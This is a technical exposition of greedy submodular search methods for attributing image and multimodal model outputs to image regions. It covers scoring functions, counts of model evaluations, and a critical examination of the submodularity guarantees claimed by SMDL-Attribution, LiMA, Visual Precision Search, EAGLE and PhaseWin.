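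The second side also requires an extra forward pass. To score a candidate region e, the search runs the model once on S ∪ {e} and once on everything else. SMDL-Attribution needs a third pass, through the evidential network. Effectiveness adds little computation because the features of each region alone don't change during the search. Computing them takes n passes at the start, and after that the term requires only distances between stored vectors.

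### LiMA's objective

LiMA keeps all four terms but changes their weights:

F(S) = 20 · consistency + 5 · collaboration + 0.05 · confidence + 0.01 · effectiveness

It also drops the evidential network. The LiMA paper, *Less is More*, computes confidence from the entropy of the explained model's own class probabilities p_c, where C is the number of classes:

confidence(S) = 1 + (sum over all classes of p_c ln p_c) / ln C

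This is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over all classes and 1 when it puts all of it on one. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, an even split between two classes still gives about 0.90. Like the evidential version, the term doesn't depend on which class is most probable, but its weight of 0.05 limits the harm this can do. It needs no extra forward pass, because the run that gives consistency also gives the class probabilities. LiMA's score therefore takes two evaluations per candidate. For models that link images with text, the target vector t comes from the text encoder.

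The paper tested the terms on ImageBind with ImageNet photographs:

| Terms used | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7463 | 0.1280 |
| Consistency and collaboration | 0.7403 | 0.1290 |
| Consistency only | 0.6324 | 0.2567 |
| Collaboration only | 0.5598 | 0.1031 |
| All but consistency | 0.5595 | 0.1115 |
| All but collaboration | 0.6432 | 0.2570 |

Leaving out both confidence and effectiveness worsens Insertion AUC by only 0.0060 and Deletion AUC by 0.0010, which is a good argument for the simpler two-sided score. Removing consistency improves Deletion AUC from 0.1280 to 0.1115, contrary to the paper's claim that removing any of the four terms makes both measures worse, but it also makes Insertion AUC much lower.

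The consistency and collaboration terms depend on each other more on images that ImageBind misclassifies. Average highest confidence is 0.6392 without collaboration, 0.6113 without consistency and 0.7557 with both. Collaboration helped much less on the misclassified birds, so how much it helps on errors seems to vary with the model and the images.

Gu and colleagues describe LiMA's score as two-sided, and its main terms are, but the published weights count the response to the selected regions four times as heavily as the response to the rest. In their own comparisons, Gu and colleagues give both sides a weight of 1.

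In the 2024 ablation, the consistency and collaboration terms reached an Insertion AUC of only 0.3617 on Celeb-A face images. LiMA gives these two terms nearly all the weight in its score, and it later reached 0.5849 with 49 superpixels. The two experiments differed in more than their regions, but the gap suggests that the earlier result was poor more because the regions were tiny and scattered than because of the terms themselves.

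### Object detectors and image captions

The two-sided score depends on the model only through G, so it can explain other kinds of output if one can find a suitable number to use as G. For image classification, Gu and colleagues use the class probability.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a confidence for each class. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, explain one object at a time, given its box b and its class. Their response is

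G(S) = the largest value of IoU(b, b_i) × s_i over all boxes b_i that the detector returns

Here s_i is the detector's confidence that box i contains the class, and IoU (intersection over union) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If one box has an IoU of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.3, and another has an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8, their products are 0.27 and 0.40, and G(S) would be the larger product, 0.40. The product is high only if a single box is in the right place and has the right class.

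Chen and colleagues call G(S) the clue score and 1 − G(V∖S) the collaboration score, and add the two. They include boxes with very low confidence, which a detector would normally discard, to keep the search from getting stuck in a local optimum. Early in the search, when most of the image is hidden, a detector may produce no confident boxes. If G ignored the weak ones, many candidates would tie at zero.

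They tested the clue and collaboration scores, separately and together, on MS COCO photographs with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions of what to find. The clue score alone gave an Insertion AUC of 0.5370 and a Deletion AUC of 0.0799. Adding collaboration raised Insertion only to 0.5459 but cut Deletion by more than half, to 0.0375. Collaboration alone had almost the same Deletion AUC, at 0.0378, but an Insertion AUC of 0.3632. As on the birds and with ImageBind, the clue score mainly improved Insertion and collaboration mainly improved Deletion.

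When a detector misses an object or gives it the wrong class, the method uses the true box and class as the target and searches for regions that would have led to the correct detection. Florence-2 is a harder case because it writes out its boxes as text and gives no confidence scores, so Chen and colleagues have to use IoU alone. IoU doesn't distinguish a high-confidence box from an equally well-placed one that is close to disappearing, and they report that this makes it harder to find the regions whose removal quickly breaks the detection.

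For a model that describes images in words, the output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. EAGLE, the method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduce, lets the user choose which tokens to explain. Its response is

G(S) = sum over the chosen tokens of the probability of that token, given S, the prompt and all earlier tokens of the original answer

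One of the paper's examples is a caption about a cat perched on a banana tree. Choosing only the token "cat" gives a score for how well a set of regions supports that word, while choosing every token gives a score for the whole sentence. The earlier words stay fixed even when the model would have written something else from the masked image. Every set of regions is therefore scored on the same text, and a single forward pass can give the probabilities of all the chosen tokens. EAGLE calls G(S) the insight score and pairs it with a necessity score, which adds up one minus each token's probability when the regions in S are hidden. The insight and necessity scores again add up to the two-sided score, up to a constant. In their caption experiments, Gu and colleagues use the mean of the token probabilities instead of their sum, which doesn't change the ranking because the number of chosen tokens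 is fixed.

The papers on SMDL-Attribution, LiMA and Visual Precision Search all claim that their scores are submodular, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE's score may not be strictly submodular.

Some words in a caption hardly depend on the image. After "perched", the word "on" is likely whichever regions are visible, so it adds about the same amount to every set's score and has little effect on which region is chosen next. To find such words, EAGLE tracks each token's probability as the ranked regions are added one by one, and sums how far it is above its lowest value at each step. If a token's probability is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 over three steps, the total is 0 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Comparing only the first and last values would give 0.1 and suggest that the image barely mattered. A token that stays at 0.9 throughout gets 0, which EAGLE treats as a sign that the model is relying on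 the surrounding text.

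## The greedy search and the count of its model evaluations

Once the image has regions and every set of regions has a score, the search itself is short. In the pseudocode of the original *Less is More* it takes five lines:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Add each remaining region e to S in turn, and compute F(S ∪ {e}).
3. Keep the region that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has k regions.

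The candidate with the highest score also has the largest marginal gain, since every gain in a search step is measured from the same F(S). That score then becomes F(S) for the next step, so computing the gains requires no extra model evaluations.

The loop stops only when it has selected k regions. If every remaining region would lower the score, the loop adds the one that lowers it least. It never removes a region, so a poor early choice stays in the set.

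### An example with four regions

Suppose an image has four regions, a, b, c and d, and the search ranks all of them (the scores are invented):

| Search step | Subsets scored | Region selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.50, b 0.45, c 0.20, d 0.05 | a |
| 2 | ab 0.55, ac 0.80, ad 0.52 | c |
| 3 | abc 0.85, acd 0.82 | b |
| 4 | abcd 0.95 | d |

The search scores 10 subsets and returns the order a, c, b, d. It does not score the other five: bc (0.70), bd (0.90), cd (0.25), abd (0.92) and bcd (0.91). These include the best pair, bd, and the best set of three, abd.

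Region d scores only 0.05 at the first step, but it adds 0.45 once b is visible. Greedy search starts with a, which scores 0.05 more than b, and from then on compares only sets that contain a. It therefore never evaluates the pair of b and d, which scores 0.90, and ends up with a pair that scores 0.80.

The mistake also affects the full ordering. As a measure of its quality, take the mean score of its prefixes:

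- a, c, b, d: (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.775
- b, d, a, c: (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.805

The second order is the best of all 24. It's worse than the greedy order after one region, better after two and three, and equal at the end. So greedy search can miss the best order even though each step is the best available at the time.

### Deriving the count

The first step scores n regions, the second n − 1, and step i scores n − i + 1. Selecting k regions therefore means scoring

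n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = kn − k(k − 1)/2

subsets. Two selections from four regions take 8 − 1 = 7, which matches the first two rows of the table. For a full ordering, k = n and the sum becomes n(n + 1)/2, or 10 for four regions.

A two-sided score needs two forward passes per subset, so a full ordering takes

2 × n(n + 1)/2 = n(n + 1)

evaluations. SMDL-Attribution needs three passes per subset and another n at the start, so ordering its 98 face regions takes 3 × 4,851 + 98 = 14,651 forward passes per photograph.

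Doubling n almost quadruples the number of model evaluations needed for a full ordering. Halving the side of each square region quadruples n, so going from a 5 × 5 grid to a 10 × 10 grid raises the two-sided count from 650 to 10,100, a factor of 15.5. This growth is why SMDL-Attribution uses a prior to group its patches into fewer regions, and why later methods such as PhaseWin and the bidirectional search in the LiMA paper, *Less is More*, try to avoid making all of these evaluations.

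### Comparing the formula with reported averages

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, proposed counting forward passes as a hardware-independent measure of computation. That paper and the longer PhaseWin paper of June 2026 both report the average count for plain greedy search with a two-sided score, so the formula can be checked. The last column below gives the n at which n(n + 1) equals the reported average.

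| Task and model | Regions requested | n(n + 1) | Reported average | Implied n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on MS COCO, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,550 | 2,548.8 | 50.0 |
| Detection on MS COCO, Grounding DINO | 64 | 4,160 | 4,132.7 | 63.8 |
| Detection on MS COCO, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 100.0 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO), Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,550 | 2,290.6 | 47.4 |
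| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64 | 4,160 | 4,168.6 | 64.1 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 4,160 | 2,931.5 | 53.6 |
| Classification on ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 | 2,550 | 1,735.9 | 41.2 |

The formula fits the detection runs almost perfectly, but the match at 100 regions may not mean much. Gu and colleagues report exactly 10,100 evaluations for all eight of their greedy runs at that setting, while their averages for 50 regions vary with the dataset, so they may have calculated the 100-region figure instead of counting it. The averages for 50 and 64 regions are better evidence because they differ slightly from the formula, as real counts would.

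Gu and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that they divided each ImageNet photograph into 50 SLIC superpixels, but the search needed only about 1,736 evaluations, a third fewer than the 2,550 that 50 regions would require. SLIC probably produced fewer regions than requested, because the requested number is only a target and common implementations merge small leftover fragments into their neighbours. About 41 regions would give the reported count, since 41 × 42 = 1,722. The true average is probably slightly lower than the implied 41.2, because images with many regions weigh more heavily in an average of n(n + 1) than in an average of n.

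The caption experiments support this reading. Gu and colleagues used the same 275 photographs for both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that describes images in words, and asked for 64 regions each time. The greedy count was 4,168.6 for the smaller model and 2,931.5 for the larger one. They attribute the gap to the segmentation methods, SLICO for the smaller model and apparently SLIC for the larger one, because one of them tends to produce fewer regions. The lower count implies that the segmentation produced about 84% of the requested regions, close to the 82% on ImageNet.

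The ImageNet search seems unlikely to have stopped early, because Gu and colleagues report Insertion and Deletion AUC for these runs, and both require a full ordering of the regions. Stopping early would come very close to matching the count, though, since selecting 22 of 50 regions takes 1,738 evaluations.

Two of the gaps remain unexplained. The average of 4,168.6 is slightly above the value the formula gives, so either some photographs had more than 64 regions or the counter included a few extra passes. On RefCOCO, the average was 2,290.6 with Grounding DINO but 2,547.8 with Florence-2, although Gu and colleagues requested 50 regions for both.

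The number of evaluations does not depend on the model's outputs. On misclassified ImageNet photographs, Gu and colleagues ran the search once for the class the model had predicted and once for the correct class. With CLIP ViT-L/14, both searches averaged 1,755.77 evaluations per photograph, and the two averages also matched for each of the other two classifiers. Easy and hard images need the same number of evaluations if they have the same number of regions. For the 5,000 correctly classified photographs used with CLIP ViT-L/14, the total comes to about 8.7 million evaluations.

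### Evaluations, search steps and time

A count of forward passes is useful for comparing searches on the same model, but it is a poor measure of running time. One pass through a large detector takes much longer than one through a small classifier, and the time also depends on how many passes can run at once.

The candidates within a search step don't depend on each other, so the program can prepare all the masked images and send them through the model together as a batch. The steps, however, have to run in order. In the four-region example, the program can't determine that the next candidates are ab, ac and ad until the first step has selected a.

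With 50 regions, a two-sided score and a machine that handles 32 images at a time, the first step needs four batches for its 100 masked images, and the last step needs one batch for two images. The whole search takes 104 batches. If images from different steps could share a batch, all 2,550 would fit in 80.

RISE has no such constraint, because it can draw all its random masks at the start. Its 5,000 evaluations fill 157 batches of 32, so greedy search needs fewer batches on this machine. On hardware that handles 1,000 images at a time, RISE would need five batches, while greedy search would still need 50, one for each step. Greedy search could then be slower, even though it uses half as many evaluations. But for someone who pays per image to use a model over the internet, the evaluation count is still the right measure.

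### The 2024 timing test

In the original *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues measured how long the search takes with n = 98 as they varied k. They report an "almost linear" increase in time with the number of selected regions.

The cumulative number of evaluations should rise more slowly with each step, because the first of the 98 steps scores 98 subsets and the last scores one. Selecting the first 49 regions takes 49 × 98 − 49 × 48/2 = 3,626 of the 4,851 evaluations, or about 75%, so the second half of the ordering should take only about a quarter of the time. In general, selecting a fraction q of the regions takes roughly 1 − (1 − q)² of the evaluations, which is 44% for the first quarter of the regions and 94% for the first three quarters.

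Batching could explain the difference. The face images are small, and Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on an NVIDIA 3090, a fairly powerful graphics card. If it processes 98 small images in about the same time as 20, and each step also has some fixed overhead, then each step takes about the same time and the total grows linearly with k. They don't break the time down, so this is a guess. The formula is also nearly linear while k is small. The first 20 selections score 1,770 subsets, only 10% fewer than if every step had scored all 98.

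Chen and colleagues name computation time as the main limitation of their method. They advise keeping n small, either by using a coarser grid or by putting more patches into each region. By the formula, reducing n is the most effective change, since halving it cuts the evaluations for a full ordering by about three quarters, whereas halving k cuts them by only a quarter.

### Stopping after a few regions

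Many uses of an explanation need only the most important regions. The table gives the number of evaluations for k selections with a two-sided score, and what share of a full ordering that is:

| Regions selected | 50 regions in the image | 100 regions in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 480 (19%) | 980 (10%) |
| 10 | 910 (36%) | 1,910 (19%) |
| 25 | 1,900 (75%) | 4,400 (44%) |
| 50 | 2,550 (100%) | 7,550 (75%) |
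| 100 | – | 10,100 (100%) |

If k stays fixed, the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to n. Going from 50 regions to 100 roughly doubles the evaluations needed to select 10 regions, but roughly quadruples those needed to order all of them. The quadratic growth that later papers set out to remove therefore comes from ranking every region. Selecting the top 10 of 100 small regions takes 1,910 evaluations, fewer than ordering 50 larger ones completely.

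The share of time saved may be larger or smaller than these shares of evaluations. If time is linear in k, as in the 2024 test, stopping halfway saves half the time but only a quarter of the evaluations.

Insertion AUC and Deletion AUC can't be computed if the search stops early, because each averages the confidence over the whole ordering. Chen and colleagues set k = n whenever they report them. A partial search still gives the confidence on the selected set, the drop in confidence when that set is hidden, and the peak confidence so far. For example, finding the highest confidence within the first 25% of the image requires selecting only a quarter of the regions. The overall peak may come late, so finding it requires the full ordering.

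With a two-sided score, a full run of the search also gives both test curves without further model evaluations, as long as the test hides regions in the same way as the search. The search has already run the model on every prefix of the ordering and on the regions outside each prefix.

The search can also stop early and rank the remaining regions by a rule that needs fewer model evaluations, such as their scores from the first step. In the four-region example, stopping after a and c and then ranking b ahead of d by their first-step scores gives the complete greedy order after 7 subsets instead of 10. Stopping after a alone gives a, b, c, d, whose mean prefix score is 0.7125 instead of 0.775. An AUC calculated from such an ordering depends partly on the rule used to rank the remaining regions, so it isn't comparable with the AUC of a full greedy search.

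## Whether the greedy guarantee applies

In the four-region example, greedy search selected a pair that scored 0.80, while the best pair scored 0.90. On a real photograph the loss could be larger, and it would be hard to detect without testing every set of regions. A 1978 theorem limits how much greedy search can lose for some set functions. The original *Less is More* relies on this theorem, so Chen and colleagues had to show that their four-term score meets its conditions.

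### The theorem and its proof

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher considered a set function F that is monotone and submodular and gives the empty set a score of zero. Let S_k be the set that greedy search selects in k steps, and S* the best set of k regions. They proved that

F(S_k) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · F(S*) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(S*)

The first bound is 75% of the best score for two regions and 65% for ten. It approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of regions, k, grows.

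The proof compares the best set with S_i, the set that greedy search has selected after i steps:

1. F is monotone, so F(S*) ≤ F(S_i ∪ S*).
2. Now add the regions of S* to S_i one at a time. F is submodular, so each region adds at most its marginal gain given S_i alone.
3. Greedy search takes the largest marginal gain available, so none of these gains exceeds the rise at the next search step, F(S_{i+1}) − F(S_i).

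S* has k regions, so

F(S*) ≤ F(S_i) + k · (F(S_{i+1}) − F(S_i))

Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best score. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap is left, which is always below 1/e.

The requirement that the empty set score zero matters little here, because the bound still holds if that score is positive. The other two conditions matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier recognises a species, with a score of 0.90, only when the head and tail are both visible, and each patch of grass adds 0.01 (invented figures). Neither the head nor the tail adds anything alone, so a greedy search for two regions picks two patches of grass and scores 0.02, about 2% of the best score.

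When the conditions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction of the best possible score than greedy search does unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gu and colleagues cite this result in their 2025 conference paper on PhaseWin. The guarantee applies to the first k regions for every k, so for a full ordering, the average score over all prefixes would be at least 63% of the best possible average.

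### The 2024 proof of submodularity

Chen and colleagues state two lemmas, that their score is submodular and that it is monotone. For both, they assume that the added region is "contributing to model interpretation".

For the confidence, consistency and collaboration terms, the proof of the first lemma approximates the network with a linear function. If a region is small, adding it changes the network's output by roughly the gradient times the change in the pixels. The proof treats this change in output as small whether the region is added to a set S_a or to a larger set S_b that contains S_a, and concludes that the difference between the two marginal gains is about zero.

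This doesn't prove submodularity, which depends on the sign of that difference. If a region adds 0.030 to the smaller set and 0.034 to the larger one, the difference is close to zero but the function isn't submodular. The same reasoning would equally show that the score is supermodular, meaning that gains never shrink as the set grows.

Small gains can't be ignored either, because they are what the search compares. If the consistency term rises by 0.8 over the 25 regions of a bird photograph, the average gain is only 0.032. The proof's linear approximation also omits the interaction that matters, which is the change in one region's gradient after another region becomes visible.

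Chen and colleagues justify treating the change as small partly by noting that the new region does not overlap the regions already selected. But a network's output can be sensitive to pixels that are currently black. Revealing each bird region also changes 4% of the image's pixels from black to their full values, so the straight-line approximation may be poor.

The second lemma largely assumes its conclusion, since it shows that adding a region raises the score if the region helps. For the confidence term, it assumes the gradient product is positive, although the first lemma set the same product to zero. A full ordering has to include every region, even those that don't help. *Less is More* reports in its introduction that a few regions can give higher confidence than the complete image, so some of the remaining regions must lower the classifier's confidence.

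### A check of the effectiveness term

The proof treats the effectiveness term without a linear approximation. A new region contributes its distance from the nearest selected region, but it may also become the nearest neighbour of others and reduce their distances. The total reduction is ε_a when the region joins S_a and ε_b when it joins S_b. The gain is the new region's own distance minus this reduction.

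Chen and colleagues correctly say that the new region's own distance cannot be greater in the larger set. They then claim that ε_b is at least as large as ε_a, because the larger set has more regions whose distances can shrink. But those regions may already have close neighbours, in which case the new region reduces their distances very little.

A small example shows this. It does not come from the paper, and it tests only the effectiveness term, not the full score. Take feature vectors in a plane, described by their angles, and measure distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The new vector is at 30°:

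| Vectors already selected | Score before | Score after | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 1.000 | 0.402 | −0.598 |
| 0°, 24° and 60° | 0.364 | 0.231 | −0.133 |

In the first row, the vectors at 0° and 60° are far apart until the new vector is added between them. Adding it gives a reduction of 0.732, much more than its own distance of 0.134. In the second row, the vector at 24° has already caused most of that reduction, so only 0.138 is left. ε_b is therefore smaller than ε_a, contrary to the proof.

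Both gains are negative, so the term isn't monotone, as the earlier wing example showed. The gain also rises from −0.598 to −0.133 when the set grows, so the term isn't submodular. For the second lemma, Chen and colleagues assume that the reductions in distance are small because the search tends to select effective regions.

The other three terms could offset these violations in the full sum, but nothing in the proof suggests that they do. In the ablation on the face images, effectiveness appeared to largely determine the ranking, so its violations probably matter there.

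### Why the two-sided score cannot be submodular

In June 2026, Gu and colleagues published a stronger objection, which applies to the two-sided score

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S)

They proved that if this score is submodular, it must be modular, whatever the response G is. Their proof works with unions and intersections of sets, but marginal gains give a shorter one. When a region e joins S, the score rises for two reasons. Showing e raises the response to the selected regions, and hiding e lowers the response to the rest. If T is the set of all regions outside S other than e, then

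gain of e in F, given S = (gain of e in G, given S) + (gain of e in G, given T)

Swapping S and T leaves the sum unchanged. A region's gain in F is therefore the same given S as given T. In particular, its gain when nothing is selected equals its gain when everything else is selected.

If F is submodular, the gain from adding a region e can never rise as the set grows from empty to complete. But that gain must be the same at the end as at the start, so it can't fall at any point either. Each region's gain is therefore constant, which makes F modular. By the same argument, F can be supermodular only if it is modular.

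Suppose an image has three regions, and any one of them is enough for a response of 0.9:

| Regions selected | G(S) | G(V∖S) | F(S) | Gain in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The response G is submodular here, with gains of 0.9, 0 and 0. The two-sided score isn't, because its gain rises from 0 back to 0.9 at the last step, when no region is left outside the set to support the prediction.

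The invented bird's two-sided score is modular: the gain is always 0.45 for each wing and 0.50 for the beak. Greedy search is guaranteed to find the best set for such a score, but so is scoring each region once and sorting. So if the 1978 theorem applied to a two-sided score, the search would be unnecessary.

Gu and colleagues dismiss the modular case because regions in real images can be redundant or can work together. That reason is not quite enough, since the bird's wings are redundant and its two-sided score is still modular. An interaction between regions rules out the modular case when its strength depends on what else is visible. In the three-region example, two regions overlap completely when the third is hidden. Once the third is visible, the response is already at its maximum, so adding either of the two has no effect and they no longer interact.

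The result covers the consistency and collaboration terms of the 2024 score, which together have the two-sided form up to a constant. It doesn't cover the full four-term sum, because the confidence and effectiveness terms have no matching terms for the hidden regions. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the first lemma of *Less is More*. The result also covers the scores of Visual Precision Search and EAGLE, which have this form and no additional terms.

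The argument also requires equal weights on the two sides, but LiMA's published weights are 20 and 5. With those weights, the bird's score is submodular but not modular. The three-region example is still not submodular, with gains of 18, 0 and 4.5. Unequal weights therefore allow the score to be submodular for some images but don't guarantee it.

### Response curves of two detectors

The results of a search can also reveal violations of submodularity. If greedy search maximises a submodular function, the gain can never increase from one step to the next. Let a be the region selected at one step and b the region selected at the next. By submodularity, b adds no more after a than it would have added before a. Greedy search chose a first, so b would have added no more than a did at that step. The second gain is therefore at most the first, and a plot of the score against the number of regions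 must be concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. A convex curve, which gets steeper, would show that the function isn't submodular.

Gu and colleagues plot such curves for two object detectors on the same image. The Grounding DINO curve is roughly concave, with some local exceptions, and the Florence-2 curve is strongly convex. They conclude that Grounding DINO relies mostly on redundant evidence and Florence-2 on regions that work together, and that neither pattern is universal. In the text of their 2025 paper, they had called Florence-2 almost universally submodular, although they described its curve as completely convex in the figure.

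These insertion curves show the response G, but the search behind them maximised the two-sided score. In the invented bird example, a search on the two-sided score reveals the beak first and then the wings, so the response rises by 0.30, 0.35 and 0.05. The second rise is larger than the first even though the bird's response is submodular. The local exceptions in the Grounding DINO curve could have the same cause.

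The Florence-2 curve is harder to explain this way. If G is submodular, the first region chosen in a two-sided search must raise the response at least as much as the last one does. This is because the first region has the largest two-sided gain at the start, and that gain is at most twice the amount by which the region raises the response. The last region's two-sided gain at the start is at least twice the amount by which it later raises the response. A curve that gets steeper all the way has a larger increase at the last region than at the first, so Florence-2's response on that image is not submodular.

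Even so, the curve is weak evidence about the score that the search maximised. If the response were the square of the fraction of regions revealed, its curve would be convex, but the two-sided score would rise by the same amount at every step and would be modular. The argument that the two-sided score is not submodular therefore depends on the proof. The two curves come from a single image and are evidence about G.

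### Weak submodularity

Greedy search can still have a guarantee when a function is not submodular. The usual approach is to measure how far it departs from submodularity. The submodularity ratio γ compares what several regions add separately with what they add together:

γ = smallest value of (sum of the separate gains, given L) / (joint gain, given L)

The minimum is over all sets L contained in the greedy selection and all groups of at most k other regions. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) notes that a function is submodular if and only if the ratio is at least 1 for all pairs of sets. A function is called weakly submodular if its ratio is positive but may be below 1.

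Das and Kempe proved in 2011 that greedy search on a monotone function with ratio γ reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, a result that *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026) restates. The earlier proof changes only in its second step, where the regions of S* together may now gain as much as 1/γ times the sum of their separate gains. Each search step therefore closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k. The guarantee is 63% of the best score for a ratio of 1, 39% for 0.5 and 10% for 0.1.

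In the four-region example from the previous section, greedy search selected a and then c. Once a is selected, b alone would add 0.05 to the score and d alone would add 0.02, but together they would add 0.42. The ratio for this pair is 0.07/0.42, or about 0.17, which is the lowest in a search for two regions. This ratio guarantees only 15% of the best score, although greedy search reached 89%.

The bound can be even less informative for a two-sided score. In the example where any one of three regions is enough alone, once one is selected, adding either of the other two doesn't change the score, but adding both raises it by 0.9. The ratio is therefore zero, which makes the guarantee zero. Greedy search still finds the best set of every size because the regions are interchangeable.

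*Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) tightens the bound with a second quantity, the curvature α, which measures how much gains can shrink as the set grows. It lies between 0 and 1, and the guarantee becomes

(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ))

For a ratio γ of 0.5, this gives a guarantee of 39% with a curvature of 1 and 44% with a curvature of 0.5. As the curvature approaches 0, where the function is supermodular, the guarantee approaches γ. The supermodular case might fit a response like Florence-2's if the search used that response directly. A two-sided score can be supermodular only if it is also modular.

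These bounds still require a monotone function. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) extends weak submodularity to functions that can decrease, and shows that a randomised greedy algorithm keeps some of the guarantees. This setting is closer to image attribution, where revealing a distracting region can lower the score. However, SMDL-Attribution and the methods derived from it always take the best candidate, so a guarantee for a randomised algorithm doesn't apply to them.

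The larger difficulty is finding γ for a neural network. With 50 regions and k = 10, the case where L is empty already requires scoring about 10 billion groups of ten regions, which would reveal the best set and make a bound unnecessary. Sampling groups takes less computation but gives only an upper bound on γ, so it can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong. Gu and colleagues mention the ratio in a remark on their assumptions but don't give its value for any model.

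Elenberg and colleagues relied on weak submodularity in 2017. The 2024 paper claimed full submodularity, which would have given a fixed guarantee of 63% of the optimal value without estimating a submodularity ratio.

### Assuming that regions form blocks

Gu and colleagues propose a different replacement in the paper that contains the modularity theorem. They suppose that the regions fall into blocks with a shared meaning. For example, all the superpixels on a bird's left wing might form one block. The first region selected from a block supplies nearly all the block's value, and later ones add little. In symbols,

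F(S) = Φ(B(S)) + R(S)

B(S) is the set of blocks that have at least one region in S. Φ is a monotone submodular function of these blocks, and each region adds at most a small amount ε to the remainder R.

For plain greedy search, the resulting guarantee is

F(S_k) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · (F(S*) − kε)

This is the 1978 bound with an allowance for the remainder. If the best set of ten regions scores 1.5 and ε is 0.01, the guaranteed score is 0.65 × 1.4, or about 0.91.

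PhaseWin has a lower guarantee because it may accept a region that isn't the best available and may discard weak candidates. Let κ be the smallest fraction of the best available gain that it accepts. It discards candidates whose gains are below a fraction ρ of the gain of the region just accepted. The factor in front becomes

(1 − (1 − κ(1 + kρ)/k)^k) / (1 + kρ)

With k = 10, κ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.01, the guarantee is 55% instead of 65%. For full orderings, Gu and colleagues also assume that PhaseWin never discards the last candidate from an untouched block. They consider this assumption mild because they set ρ very low.

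The symmetry that Gu and colleagues used for the modularity theorem creates a serious problem for the block assumption. If a block contains at least two regions, adding one of them when nothing is selected gains at least the block's value, because that region is the first from its block. Adding the same region when everything else is selected gains at most ε, because the block is already represented. These two gains are equal in a two-sided score, so the block's value can't exceed ε. But Gu and colleagues also assume, for PhaseWin's approximate selection rules and in their speed analysis, that every new block adds more than ε.

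Both assumptions can hold for a two-sided score only if every block contains a single region. The number of blocks then equals the number of regions, and the argument that PhaseWin's computation grows linearly fails because it depends on the number of blocks staying fixed as the number of regions grows. The bird example shows the conflict. If its two wings formed a block, the second wing should add almost nothing, but in the two-sided score it adds 0.45, exactly as much as the first.

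The assumption is a better fit for a search on G alone, where the second wing adds 0.10 after the first adds 0.40. Gu and colleagues' framework allows this choice, but they use the two-sided score in their experiments.

They also need to connect the two-sided score F, which the search maximises, to the response G, which insertion measures. They assume that F lies between two straight-line functions of G:

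λ₁G(S) + b₁ ≤ F(S) ≤ λ₂G(S) + b₂

To show that some such condition is necessary, they construct an example in which F contains no information. The regions lie in a row, and the response counts the borders between visible and hidden regions. Swapping the visible and hidden regions leaves this count unchanged, and the response to the complete image is zero. The two-sided score is therefore zero for every set, and the search may return any order. With five regions, revealing the first two gives a response of 1, while revealing the second and fourth gives 4. With 50 regions, revealing them from left to right never gives more than 1, although the best set gives 49.

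No image classifier is likely to behave like this, and Gu and colleagues use the example only to prove that the two-sided score alone can't guarantee a good response. Any bounded response satisfies their condition for some choice of constants, but the guarantee may then be useless. For example, a monotone response always satisfies it with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = G(V), but the resulting lower bound on the response is never above zero.

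### Is approximate submodularity enough?

The usual reply is that greedy search works well even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, published in July 2026 with Chen among its authors, takes this position, describing its search as inspired by submodular optimisation without relying on a formal guarantee. It argues that greedy ordering remains effective when the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, because the first regions selected usually bring the largest gains and later ones repeat evidence already found.

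How good the approximation has to be depends on k. Suppose a region's gain can grow by at most δ as the selected set grows. Repeating the proof of the 1978 theorem with this allowance gives

F(S_k) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · (F(S*) − kδ)

If the search selects ten regions and the best possible score is 1, violations of 0.01 lower the guaranteed score from 0.65 to 0.59, and violations of 0.1 remove the guarantee. Each region in the best set adds 0.1 on average, so violations have to be small compared with that gain, not just with the total score.

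A two-sided score can meet this condition over all sets only if it is nearly modular. If a region's gain falls by 0.3 after some other regions are selected, it must rise back by 0.3 by the time all the others are selected, so δ is at least 0.3.

But the proof for k regions only involves sets of up to 2k − 1 regions. Suppose an image has 50 regions, and any one of them is enough for a response of 0.9. The two-sided gains are 0.9 for the first region, 0 for the next 48 and 0.9 for the last. Only the last gain violates submodularity. The proof for ten regions involves sets of at most 19, on which the gains never rise, so the guarantee of 65% still holds. The modularity theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for nontrivial full orderings, but not for small sets.

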